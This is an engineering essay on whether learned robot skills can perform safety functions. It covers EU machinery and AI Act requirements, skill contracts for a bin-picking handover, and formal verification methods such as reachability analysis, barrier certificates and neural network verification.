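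The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" favours excluding frozen policies. It suggests a machine that changes by itself in use, and recital 32 similarly refers to risks from an intended evolution of behaviour during the product's life. A frozen policy does not change, although it may act unexpectedly in a new situation.

The purpose of the rule, however, suggests that it also covers networks frozen before sale. Recital 54 justifies third-party assessment by the data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity of these systems. Freezing a network doesn't make it less dependent on its training data or easier to inspect. If freezing were enough to avoid the rule, a manufacturer could switch off learning just before sale and assess the same opaque network itself, without a notified body.

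The wording seems to favour exclusion slightly, but a cautious manufacturer would involve a notified body anyway. The case for inclusion is stronger if the manufacturer collects data from its customers' robots and sends out a retrained network every month, because the product then learns over time even though each version is frozen. Under Recital 32, manufacturers are already expected to include foreseen software updates in the risk assessment.

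The law and TR 5469 are poorly aligned here. The law clearly requires a notified body to assess a network that keeps learning inside a safety function, but TR 5469 does not provide for such a network, since it allows only offline learning at level A1. TR 5469 offers a possible route through class II for a frozen network in the same role, but the law may not require third-party assessment of it.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

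The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers robots. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and that product must undergo third-party assessment. The meaning of "self-evolving" can decide whether that assessment is compulsory, so it probably also affects whether the system is high-risk.

Until July 2026, machinery was in Section A of the EU AI Act's first annex, so manufacturers of high-risk machines would have had to follow both the Act and the machinery rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to Section B. The Act's test for high-risk systems still applies to machinery, but most of the obligations that follow from it no longer apply directly.

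Those obligations are to return through the Machinery Regulation. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act where these exist.

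As a result, there are a little over 18 months when the Machinery Regulation applies without these additional AI requirements. Ståhl and Romani (2026) call this a limbo in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. In their example, a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a worker, and no record exists to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that standards can't fill the gap because standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

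EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, is more relaxed in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It points out that the general health and safety requirements remain fully in force and that lawmakers intended to reorganise the AI obligations, not abolish them. It also concedes that the real effect depends on what the Commission writes. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules to 2 August 2028 for products that stayed in Section A, so the move to Section B is not the main reason workers will have to wait for those protections.

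The Omnibus also rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The definition now covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, and excludes AI that serves only non-safety purposes such as automation or convenience. A manufacturer probably can't exclude the handover skill by calling it automation if the skill can cut a worker by presenting a sharp edge. Even then, the skill would be high-risk only if the machine needed third-party assessment. The Machinery Regulation's definition is narrower, because it requires a component to be intended for a safety function and sold separately.

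### Should learned components perform safety functions at all?

Some engineers would keep AI out of safety functions entirely. *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?*, a white paper from Omron, which makes robots and safety equipment, gives two reasons. Safety systems often detect faults by comparing two channels that receive the same input. If two AI channels disagree, Omron argues, engineers can't tell whether one has failed, because different answers may be normal for such systems. Functional safety calculations also assume a constant failure rate, but a network's error rate changes with the situation, so a good test result is only a sample from one point in time. Omron concludes that AI should be used to improve productivity and that other equipment should handle safety. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*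 (2026) takes the same position on warehouses.

The argument about comparing channels is the weaker of the two. TR 5469 notes that AI models are often deterministic and only seem random because their surroundings are so complex. Engineers can usually make a frozen network produce the same output for the same image, so comparing two copies would reveal a hardware fault. It would not reveal a mistake that both copies make, but the same is true of two copies of ordinary software.

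The changing error rate is a more serious problem. A network that recognises hands well in June may do worse in December, when workers wear thicker gloves, so expressing its reliability as a single PFHD is misleading. But the standards don't give ordinary software a constant failure rate either. They accept software on the basis of a controlled development process and testing, so Omron's objection rules out a constant failure rate as evidence, but not other kinds of evidence.

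*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, would allow learned components if developers provide additional evidence. The IET agrees that AI methods differ greatly from those that conventional standards recommend, and wants developers to close this gap with alternative safety arguments. These would be built on ten "pillars" that include hazard analysis, data, security, human factors and maintenance. The IET recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe. It also admits that there are no generally agreed norms for good practice yet and that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

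The best reason to accept this extra work is that conventional sensors can't do some of the jobs. A laser scanner can detect that something is near the gripper, but during a handover the worker's hand is supposed to be there. To stop the arm at the right moment, a system must distinguish a hand receiving a part from a finger between the gripper's jaws, and such a system will almost certainly be learned. Keeping it out of the safety function avoids relying on a component that nobody can fully verify, but may leave a hazard without a safeguard.

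For clamping, an integrator can largely avoid the choice by adding a learned hand detector to certified force limits. The detector would stop the gripper early in most cases, and if it missed a finger, the force would stay within the limit. The detector would then be at level C, where it still needs class II evidence but the safety claim doesn't depend on it alone. Force limits don't give enough protection from parts with sharp edges, which can cut a hand even at low force. For those parts, the integrator has to rely on the detector, find another safeguard, or keep them out of the bin.

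## Can a skill be checked once instead of every command?

Performance levels grade safety functions, and a skill such as "hand over" is a safety function only if the integrator relies on it for protection. Claiming that the handover itself is safe therefore requires a definition of a skill that is exact enough to check. Checking skills could also take less work than checking every command, because the bin-picking arm has only four skills but receives hundreds of commands a second.

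### What a skill is, formally

The usual definition comes from reinforcement learning. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call a skill an option and give it three components:

- a start set I, the situations in which the option may begin
- a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each situation
- an end condition β, which gives the probability that the option stops in each situation

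Their example is opening a door. The policy controls how the robot reaches for, grasps and turns the knob, the end condition is met when the door is open, and the start set contains only situations where a door is present. A single motor command also fits the definition, as an option that lasts one step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes options as the most widely used formalism for actions that extend over time.

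Options are a tool for learning and planning, and they don't specify everything a safety claim needs. The end condition doesn't distinguish success from failure, so a handover could end because the worker has the part or because the part is on the floor. In the basic version, the end condition also depends only on the current situation, so the option can't stop after ten seconds. To allow time limits, Sutton and colleagues add a "semi-Markov" version, which can take into account everything since the option began. Some researchers drop the start set. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) lets every option start in any state, which is simpler for learning but would allow "grasp" to start with a hand in the bin.

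A skill contract fills these gaps. It consists of assumptions A, an invariant K that the skill keeps true while it runs, a set of acceptable results R, and a time limit T. Suppose the skill starts in situation s₀ and ends k steps later in situation s_k, with Δt seconds between steps. The policy obeys the contract if every run that starts in A satisfies these conditions:

- s_t is in K for every step t from 0 to k
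- s_k is in R
- k × Δt is at most T

For the handover, the contract might read as follows:

| Part of the contract | Content for "hand over" |
|---|---|
| Assumptions at the start | The gripper holds exactly one part, from the approved list, without slipping. No hand is between the jaws. The worker's face is at least half a metre away. |
| Assumptions throughout | The certified speed and force limits are active. Lighting and gloves stay within the stated operating conditions. |
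| Invariant | The gripper moves at no more than 0.25 metres per second. No sharp edge points at the worker. The gripper stays closed until the worker has pulled on the part with at least five newtons for 0.2 seconds. |
| Result: success | The worker holds the part, the gripper is open and empty, and the arm is at a standstill. |
| Result: not taken | The part is still in the closed gripper, and the arm is at a standstill. |
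| Result: dropped | The gripper is empty, and the arm stays at a standstill until the worker confirms that it can continue. |
| Time limit | Ten seconds, after which the skill ends as "not taken". |

Under the contract, the planner is at fault if it starts the handover while a hand is between the jaws, and the skill is at fault if the gripper opens before anyone has pulled.

Some lines of the contract are much easier to check than others. The arm can measure its own speed, but no sensor directly measures whether "the worker holds the part". The contract instead checks for a pull of five newtons, which a part caught on a sleeve could also produce. Most methods for checking skills have this weakness, because somebody has to translate the words of a rule into sensor readings.

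### Checking commands and checking skills

A command check tests each motor command against a limit. It covers every movement, whichever skill or planner caused it, and needs little information beyond the arm's own measurements. But the danger of a movement can depend on things the command doesn't include, such as what the arm is holding. The commands for passing someone a sponge at 0.2 metres per second may be exactly the same as those for passing a knife blade first. A speed limit strict enough for the knife would make the arm uselessly slow with the sponge, and it still might not prevent a cut.

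Many hazards depend on meaning in this way, including the gripper that opens too early. Lifting a cup is harmless if it is empty, but not if it is full of hot coffee. Sometimes the right action depends on what the robot will do next. *ManiSkillFormer* (Yu, Dabhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up a cup to pour from it. Grasping the rim is fine on its own, but the robot would collide with itself when it later tilted the cup, so it has to hold the cup by the side.

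Their system writes such knowledge into "geometric contracts". Each contract lists the points on an object that the cameras must find before a skill can run, and the direction the surface must face at those points. On a real two-armed robot, the system succeeded in 88.97% of pick-and-place attempts and 75% of tasks such as pouring and unscrewing. The contracts are meant to help skills succeed rather than to make them safe, but the same format could require the cameras to find a part's sharp edge and the gripper to hold the part on that side.

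| | Command check | Skill check |
|---|---|---|
| Typical rule | The gripper moves at no more than 0.25 metres per second | The arm never presents a part edge first |
| Information needed | Joint positions, speeds and forces | What the object is, where the person is, what step the task has reached |
| What engineers must cover | Every possible command | Every skill in the library, with every type of object |
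| Hazards it can miss | Correct-looking motion at the wrong time or with the wrong object | Dangerous motion inside the skill |

Checking skills involves far fewer cases than checking commands. Seven joints with 100 possible speeds each give 100⁷, or a hundred trillion, different commands. Four skills and 30 types of part give 120 combinations, few enough for an engineer to read the contract for each. But reading the contracts only shows that they specify the right requirements. The policy can still produce any of the hundred trillion commands, and the contract covers them only if someone shows, by proof or in some other way, that the policy satisfies it.

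*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) compared the two levels directly. A simulated agent had to cross a small city laid out as a grid. In half of the runs it was "school time", and pedestrians stood on the shortest route. On one map the agent also had a kind of inertia, a 30% chance of repeating its previous move instead of making the one it had chosen.

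The command-level check looked at the neighbouring cells and made moves into an occupied cell less likely. The skill-level check did the same with four skills, each of which drove to the next junction in one direction. For this it needed the probability that a whole skill o, started in situation s, would stay safe:

P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s₀, a₀) × P(safe | s₁, a₁) × … ]

The product runs over all steps until the skill ends, and E is the average over the ways the run could go. If each step is 99.9% safe, 100 steps together are only about 90% safe. A program called a critic learned to estimate this probability from experience, without a model of how the city worked.

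On the map with inertia, checking skills instead of commands reduced violations during training by 98% with a pretrained critic and by 75% with a critic that learned at the same time as the agent. On a larger map, the agents with command-level actions had few violations but never learned to reach the goal.

This comparison somewhat favours the skill check, because the command check looked only one step ahead and so tried to brake too late. A good part of the improvement probably came from looking further ahead, which a command check can also do. The separation rule in ISO 10218, for example, is a command-level check that includes the stopping distance. The experiment also assumed perfect sensors, correct safety rules and ready-made skills. The critic's output is an estimate, so it makes choosing a dangerous skill less likely but does not rule it out.

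The mathematics supports checking a skill once. Ascari and colleagues show that a skill's safety probability has a single well-defined value if the skill always ends within a fixed number of steps, which is a good reason to put a time limit in the contract. The value doesn't depend on the planner that chooses among the skills, so the estimate for "grasp" remains valid if an integrator replaces the planner. The estimate would no longer hold after retraining or a move to a different bench, because the value depends on the skill's own policy and surroundings.

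### Languages for writing contracts

Engineers have been writing skill contracts in formal languages for some years, mainly for drones and inspection robots. *Formalization of Robot Skills with Descriptive and Operational Models* (Lesire, Doose and Grand, 2020) introduced a language for describing skills. Each description can be translated into one form that controls the skill on the robot and another that a planner or a model checker can use to analyze it. A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach and either confirms that a rule always holds or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks the rule.

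The French aerospace laboratory ONERA maintains the language. Its *Robot Skill Language* shows how a drone's takeoff is described. Takeoff can start only if the software has authority over the drone, the drone is on the ground, no other skill is using the motors and the battery is good. The skill stops if the software loses that authority or the battery becomes critical while it runs. It can end as "at altitude", "grounded" or "emergency". The handover contract would fit this format almost line by line, with "not taken" and "dropped" as its failures.

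The language also has postconditions, such as "the drone is in the air" after a successful takeoff. The generated software checks them when the skill ends, but the code underneath has to make them true. A learned policy would be part of that code, and the language describes only the code's interface.

*Proskill* (Ingrand, 2024) adds timing constraints to skills. Its language can specify that takeoff must last between one and three seconds, and the software raises an error if it doesn't. Engineers use the same model to check the skills before the flight and to control the drone during it, which removes the risk of verifying one program and running another. Ingrand tested this on a survey mission with six basic skills, a program that combined them and a battery monitor. The model checker took 112 hours and 17 minutes to explore about 1.5 billion classes of states. It found, for example, that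 the mission could exceed its time limit because the program set no limit on how long it waited for a position signal.

This analysis doesn't require knowing how the drone takes off. The model allows each listed ending at any time between one and three seconds, and the model checker tries them all. This is convenient for a learned skill because nobody has to describe the network. But the analysis covers only the endings engineers have listed. If a handover can end with the part hooked on the worker's sleeve and no engineer has listed that ending, the analysis will miss it.

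In *Cross-Layer Formal Verification of Robotic Systems*, Raïs, Brunel and colleagues (2024) try to include the layer below. Their example robot has a skill that drives a given distance but no skill that recharges the battery, so it can't drive forever. A model checker couldn't confirm this at first because the model of the skill didn't include the battery running down. The check succeeded when the researchers gave the model a battery that loses two units for every metre, and also when they kept the simple model but added the assumption that the battery eventually stays critical.

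Adding an assumption keeps the model small, but a rule that depends on the robot's exact state requires a more detailed model. In either case, someone has to show that the real code behaves like the model, which Raïs and colleagues leave for future work. That task is difficult but familiar for ordinary code, and it is most of the difficulty in checking a neural network.

Related tools extend the same family of languages. Catalán Medina, Guiochet and colleagues (2022) provide a general fault tree, a diagram that traces a skill's failure back to its possible causes. Pelletier, Lesire and Godary-Dejean (2025) cover combinations of skills in *A formal framework for the specification and verification of robotic skills composition*. Several French laboratories have used the language, and Malafosse, Albore and colleagues (2024), in *Skill-Based Architectures in Autonomous systems*, then reported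 clear advantages but also a need for more standardised frameworks.

### VASO: contracts that a language model writes and a model checker corrects

Writing contracts by hand takes time, and language models can now produce a new skill description from a single prompt. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *VASO*, use a model checker to find and correct the errors in such descriptions. In their system, a skill has four parts:

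- Global rules apply to every skill on the robot. One example is G(people_observed → X stop), which means that whenever the robot observes a person, its next action is to stop.
- A local rule states what this particular skill should do, such as turn when there is an obstacle.
- A labelling function translates commands and sensor readings into the terms that the rules use. It determines, for instance, which velocity command counts as "stop".
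- A plan template is a short text or program that shows a language model how to write plans with the skill.

The rules use linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "always", X means "at the next step" and F means "eventually".

The system first checks whether the local rule is consistent with the global ones. It uses the model checker NuSMV to try to prove that every possible sequence of events breaks at least one rule. If the proof succeeds, the skill is contradictory, and a language model must rewrite the local rule. Of the skills the language model generated, 89% passed on the first attempt and 97% had passed after one retry.

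This check, as Yang and colleagues define it, is quite weak because the rules pass if a single sequence satisfies all of them. In their example of a contradiction, the local rule makes the robot drive forward when it observes a person, while the global rule makes it stop. A sequence in which an obstacle is always in view and no person ever appears satisfies both rules, so the check as defined would accept the pair. They report that their system rejected the pair, so the software may be stricter than the definition. A safety engineer would still want to check that the rules are compatible in every situation the robot can meet.

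Next, a language model uses the template to write a plan, either a series of velocity commands or a small program. The system turns the plan into a model with one state per command, labels each state with the labelling function, and runs NuSMV on the model. If the plan breaks a rule, the system converts the counterexample into a sentence that names the rule. A language model then revises the skill, and the cycle repeats. The language models' weights never change, so engineers can read every correction in the text of the skill.

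One skill made a drone fly in a square. The drone had to stay below ten metres, but the plan had it climb at one metre per second for ten seconds, and it would have risen slightly further before the next command took effect. The revised skill climbed at half that speed. In another case, a wheeled robot stopped as soon as a person or obstacle appeared and never moved again, which broke a rule that it should eventually continue. Correcting this took ten rounds.

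Yang and colleagues tested the method on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, and a quadcopter, with 11 rules and 400 plans. The improved skills complied with 97.2% of the rules, although the figure is given as 96.6% and about 95% elsewhere in the paper. The best competing method, which retrains the language model, reached 93.5%. Improving each skill took under 20 minutes and fewer than 100 examples. For four skills, they also tested instructions not used in the improvement. Plans for these scored 92% to 100% on safety and completed 80% to 96% of the tasks.

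The 97.2% is an average over rules, so the share of plans without any violation may be lower. A plan for the drone must satisfy up to six rules. If 2.8% of the checks failed, each in a different plan, about one plan in six would break a rule. That rate would be far too high for an arm that hands over several hundred parts a shift, unless there were another safeguard. But the system can reject a plan that fails the check before the robot runs it, so the average mostly measures how well the skill guides the planner.

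A plan that passes could still be unsafe, because a language model also writes the labelling function and nobody verifies it. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which the function calculated a drone's speed from its horizontal movement alone. It calculated the speed of a command with components of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.5 metres per second as 1.0, so the command passed, but the true speed was 1.12, above the limit. They found that such errors lowered the final safety score by less than one percentage point compared with handwritten functions. That score is an average, though, and one wrong function affects every plan that uses it.

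Perception causes a similar problem. The rule about people applies only when the robot's object detector reports a person, so if the detector misses someone, a plan that drives straight on still satisfies the rule. The method also assumes that the robot performs one skill at a time, which doesn't suit an arm that starts to reach for the next part while the worker is still taking the last one.

The main limitation for learned skills is that the model checker examines only plans, which consist of simple commands such as "forward" and "stop" whose effects are known in advance. None of the experiments included a learned motor policy. At the bin-picking bench, VASO could detect a plan that calls "hand over" before "grasp". But if "hand over" is a neural network, it appears in the plan as a single call, and the model does not include the thousands of commands that the network produces.

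### Checking the evidence before a skill starts

Even a correct contract is useful only if the robot can tell whether the contract's assumptions hold. *PIER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this step with a small program that sits between a proposed action and the robot. The program uses scores between 0 and 1 for visual confidence, contact and slip to decide whether the robot should proceed, look again or stop. By default, the robot proceeds if visual confidence is at least 0.70, contact is at least 0.65 and slip is at most 0.35. It always stops if there is a sign of overload, and it can look again only once at each stage of the task.

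Before a handover, such a program could check that the gripper is holding the part. Vision alone is a poor way to check this. In an earlier camera trial, a simple visual rule let the robot continue in all three cases where something largely blocked the view, and the vision model's confidence was about 0.93. The researchers no longer have the raw data, so they treat this result only as motivation.

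They tested the program with 1,600 combinations of inputs, all of which gave the intended decision, and with 1,200 artificial recordings. In each of five conditions, half of the 240 recordings showed a state in which the robot should proceed and half a state in which it should not, because the gripper had no contact or the object was slipping. The table gives the number of wrong decisions out of 120:

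| Condition | Proceeded wrongly, one look | Stopped wrongly, one look | Proceeded wrongly, second look allowed | Stopped wrongly, second look allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy scores | 5 | 57 | 7 | 18 |
| Missing touch readings | 0 | 42 | 0 | 18 |
| Old readings that look good | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Fresh readings that look good but are wrong | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

When scores are noisy, checking a second time makes the robot much more productive but slightly more dangerous, because a bad state that failed the first check may pass the second by luck. An integrator who adds retries to a skill should therefore count the extra wrong starts as well as the extra successes. Rejecting readings older than a tenth of a second stopped the robot in every case with old data, including the 120 in which it should have proceeded. No setting helped when fresh readings were wrong, because the program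 has nothing else to compare them with.

The program is ordinary rule logic, and a separately written set of rules made the same decisions. All the recordings were artificial, so the numbers are not failure rates for any real gripper. The results do show how a precondition can pass every software test and still allow a bad grasp.

### Skills inside a single model

All these methods assume that a skill is a separate item with a name and a boundary. A vision-language-action model uses one network for every skill, and only the instruction changes. In terms of options, the instruction "hand over the part" selects a policy π, but the network has no start set. It produces commands for any image and instruction, including "hand over the part" when the gripper is empty. It may also lack a reliable end condition, and in many layered systems the planner decides when to move on.

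An integrator can add the missing pieces around the network. A small program would accept only instructions from a fixed list, check the assumptions before it passes one on, and end the skill when it detects a listed result or the time runs out. The fixed list makes the library finite again, whereas free language allows unlimited wordings. "Hand over the part", "give her the bracket" and "pass it here, quickly" may all lead to slightly different motions, and evidence about one wording doesn't automatically apply to the others.

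*Skill-V* (2026), which deals with interactive software agents, similarly argues that describing a skill only in free-form text provides no systematic way to test it. It adds a checkable list of required steps, forbidden behaviours, preconditions and end conditions. The system can then use its own experience to revise when and how a skill applies, without changing what the skill is meant to do.

A program around the network can't separate the functions that the network combines. Yu and colleagues point out that these models combine perception, reasoning and control in one learned mapping, which makes it hard to find the source of a failure or predict behaviour in an unfamiliar situation. If the gripper opens too early, the network may have misjudged the worker's grip, or it may have followed the instruction badly and begun a different movement, such as dropping the part in a tray. Either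 failure breaks the contract, but an engineer can't tell which part of the network to correct. The skills also share the same weights, so training that improves "grasp" can change "hand over".

Even a fixed list of skills is hard to define for Figure's Helix 02, because its layers don't communicate in sentences. An integrator could still define a skill by its observable behavior, for example as everything the arm does from when the gripper closes on a part until it next opens. The contract would then apply to a period that sensors can detect, whatever the network is doing internally.

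## Can it be proved that a learned skill keeps its contract?

A proof that a skill keeps its contract covers every situation in a stated range, whereas a test covers only the situations someone tried. To prove something about the handover skill, engineers analyse the closed loop, in which the policy's command moves the arm, the sensors measure the result, and the policy computes its next command from that measurement. The analysis needs a formula for every part of the loop. A frozen policy already is one, because a neural network is a long, exact series of simple calculations. The arm, the part and the worker's hand need a model, usually written x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), where x is the state, the list of numbers that describes the situation, and u is the command.

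| Method | What it can establish | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | The loop enters no unsafe state within a fixed number of steps | A set of starting states, and a model of the robot with limits on disturbances |
| Barrier certificate | The loop never enters an unsafe state, however long it runs | A model of the robot, and a suitable function, which someone has to find |
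| Neural network verification | The network's outputs stay within limits for every input in a region | The exact network and the region of inputs |

### Enclosing every possible movement

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states, such as "the gripper is 20 to 30 centimetres from the hand". For each step, it computes a set containing every state the loop could enter next. The exact set is usually impossible to calculate, so engineers use an over-approximation, a simpler and larger shape such as a box. If no box overlaps the unsafe states, the skill is safe for the number of steps analysed. An overlap is inconclusive, because it may lie in a part of the box that no real movement reaches. The analysis can also run backwards from the unsafe states to find every state that could lead to them.

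Each box is computed from the previous one, so the excess accumulates. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, measured this on a simulated drone with a learned controller. On their longest runs, the computed set grew without limit in 42% of cases. In the others, its volume was typically 18.6 times the volume estimated from random sampling. Splitting the starting set into pieces reduced these figures to 24% and 6.2 times.

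### A barrier certificate for an approaching gripper

A barrier certificate is a function B of the state whose zero level separates the states the robot can enter from the unsafe ones. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state
- dB/dt + α(B(x)) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) ≥ 0

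The term dB/dt is the rate at which B changes as the robot follows its policy, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may fall quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero as B approaches zero, so the robot can't cross into the unsafe states.

In the simplest version of a handover, the gripper moves in a straight line towards a stationary hand. The state is the distance x between them in metres. The gripper starts 0.20 to 0.30 metres away and must never come closer than 0.05 metres, because the worker is supposed to reach across the remaining gap. The policy maps x to an approach speed π(x), so dx/dt = −π(x). A natural candidate for the barrier function is B(x) = x − 0.05, with α(B) = B.

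- At the start, B is between 0.15 and 0.25, so the first condition holds.
- Closer than 0.05 metres, B is negative, so the second holds.
- B changes at the same rate as x, so the third becomes −π(x) + x − 0.05 ≥ 0, or π(x) ≤ x − 0.05.

The gripper may therefore approach at up to 0.25 metres per second when it is 30 centimetres away and 0.10 metres per second at 15 centimetres, but it must not approach any further at 5 centimetres. Any policy that respects this limit is safe in the model, regardless of how it was trained. B can't fall below B(0)e^(−t), so a gripper that starts 30 centimetres away is still at least 6.2 centimetres away after three seconds.

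The calculation also depends on the hand keeping still. If the hand moves towards the gripper at speed w, the condition becomes π(x) + w ≤ x − 0.05. At five centimetres, the gripper can satisfy this only by retreating at least as fast as the hand advances. A hand can move at 2 metres per second and the contract limits the gripper to 0.25 metres per second, so no policy can guarantee the distance. The contract has to specify something the skill controls, such as "the gripper never moves towards a hand that is within five centimetres".

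Some disturbances, such as sensor noise, are random and have no firm limit. For these, engineers use a probabilistic version in which large values of B mean danger:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state
- B(x) ≤ p for every starting state
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state
- E[B(x_{t+1}) | x_t] ≤ B(x_t) until the robot enters an unsafe state

The last condition means that B does not rise on average from one step to the next, which makes it a supermartingale. Since B starts at p or below and its average never rises, it can reach 1 in at most a share p of runs. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is therefore at most p. With p = 0.001 and 320 handovers a shift, the guarantee would still allow about one unsafe handover every three shifts. It also assumes that the probabilities of the disturbances are known.

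### Checking the condition for a neural network

The condition π(x) ≤ x − 0.05 has to hold at every distance, and there are infinitely many. When π is a neural network, checking the condition is a task for neural network verification. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading tool does it. The tool encloses each non-linear function in the network between two straight lines and combines the lines into one linear bound on the output.

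The most common non-linear function is ReLU, which returns a positive input unchanged and returns zero for any other input. If the input y lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(y) is at most u(y − l)/(u − l).

Suppose the policy is a tiny network, π(x) = 0.8 × ReLU(x − 0.06). For distances from 0.05 to 0.30 metres, the input to ReLU lies between −0.01 and 0.24. The crudest check compares ranges. The speed π(x) is between 0 and 0.192, and the limit x − 0.05 is between 0 and 0.25. These ranges overlap, so the check is inconclusive. The linear bound does better:

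ReLU(x − 0.06) ≤ (0.24 / 0.25) × (x − 0.06 + 0.01) = 0.96 (x − 0.05)

The speed is therefore at most 0.8 × 0.96 (x − 0.05) = 0.768 (x − 0.05), which never exceeds the limit, so the proof is complete. The crude check failed because it compared the speed at 30 centimetres with the limit at 5 centimetres, and the robot is never at both distances at once.

In a larger network, the straight lines are often too loose. The tool then splits the input region and bounds each piece separately, processing tens of thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. It also searches for counterexamples, which are inputs that break the rule. It returns a proof, a counterexample, or no answer if time runs out. Developers compare such tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the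 latest round, in which the organisers ran every tool on the same type of hardware.

Such a proof is hardly worth the effort for a fixed speed limit, because a line of ordinary code can cap the speed. A proof is more useful when the permitted speed depends on the situation.

### Certificates that are themselves learned

Guessing B is easy with one state variable but rarely works with six. Engineers therefore often train a second neural network to serve as B, sometimes together with the policy. Training penalises violations of the three conditions at sampled states, which doesn't guarantee that the conditions hold everywhere. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that the chosen type of network may be unable to represent a valid certificate, or that violations may remain between the samples.

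A verifier then checks the trained certificate. If it finds a counterexample, the engineers add that state to the training data and train again, until the check succeeds or they give up. The engineers don't have to trust the training, because any certificate that passes a sound check is valid.

Newer methods include the verifier's bounds in training. Li and colleagues did this for a simulated drone moving in two dimensions, and their model was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the separate check by computing the training error over whole sets of states instead of samples, so an error of zero is itself a proof.

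Checking every state is wasteful, since a robot visits very few of them. With 100 grid points along each of six dimensions, a full check covers a trillion points, while a single path through the same space might need a hundred. Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the certificate during operation, and only near the robot's current state. Their monitor doesn't need access to the policy, but it does need a model of the robot and the limits on its commands. At each step, it does the following:

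1. It encloses all the states that the robot could reach within a chosen time.
2. If this set contains no unsafe state, the robot continues.
3. Otherwise, the monitor locates the nearby boundary where B = 0. A ReLU network divides the state space into regions in which B is linear, so the monitor can check the conditions quickly in each region along that boundary.
4. If a condition fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe, such as a switch to a backup controller.

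To warn in time, the monitor must finish each check before the next measurement and look ahead by the robot's stopping time plus two measurement intervals. For an arm that stops in 0.3 seconds, with measurements every 0.1 seconds, the monitor must look ahead 0.5 seconds.

The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite that approaches another and must stay within a safe region. The state has six variables, three for position and three for velocity. The table compares a full check in advance with the monitor's warnings using a 20-second lookahead, in tests with 323 random starting states.

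| Certificate network | Full check in advance | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, after 50 seconds | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, after 253 seconds | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No answer after 2 hours | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Invalid, after 6 seconds | 181 |

The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100-millisecond control interval. When it predicted only four seconds ahead, each of the two larger networks caused five warnings. A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere in the predicted region, so many of these runs might have ended safely. The method is also weaker near the boundary, where there are more regions to check and the fail-safe may start too late. Barrier functions can also correct a policy's commands directly, which makes them useful in runtime guards.

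### The largest systems with proofs

A seven-joint arm has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, not counting those for the part, the bin or the worker. Most proofs about learned controllers concern smaller systems. According to the survey, engineers have mostly demonstrated the step-by-step enclosure of states on small simulated robots, such as drones and simplified cars.

The most ambitious proof for a policy that acts on images covers a simulated car that must brake before an obstacle. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and analysed each one.

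| System | State variables | Learned network | Computing time | Property and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 6 | Certificate with 4 layers of 8 neurons | 253 seconds | Stays in the safe region: proved |
| Car with grey images of 32 × 32 pixels | 2 | Image network, then a controller with layers of 400 and 300 neurons | 1,043 GPU-hours | Stops in time: proved for 65% of cells, refuted for 35% |
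| Car with colour images of the same size | 2 | Image network, then the same controller | 550 GPU-hours | Stops in time: proved for 47%, refuted for 35%, open for 18% |

The refuted cells are weak evidence of the policy's quality, because the car's maximum braking is about 7.9 metres per second squared and no controller could stop it in time from nearly a third of the starting region. The computing time is more informative, since about 1,030 of the 1,043 hours went on cells that an earlier method had left unresolved.

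Shen and Chou handled far more state variables. They took 0.2 seconds to enclose two seconds of movement by six connected drones (72 state variables) and under 0.4 seconds to enclose one second of movement by a ten-joint arm (40 state variables). These tests measured the speed and tightness of the calculation but didn't prove that a learned controller obeys a safety rule. The set for the arm's tip was 1.4 to 1.5 times as wide as sampling suggested, which could be too loose for a gripper that works within centimetres of a hand.

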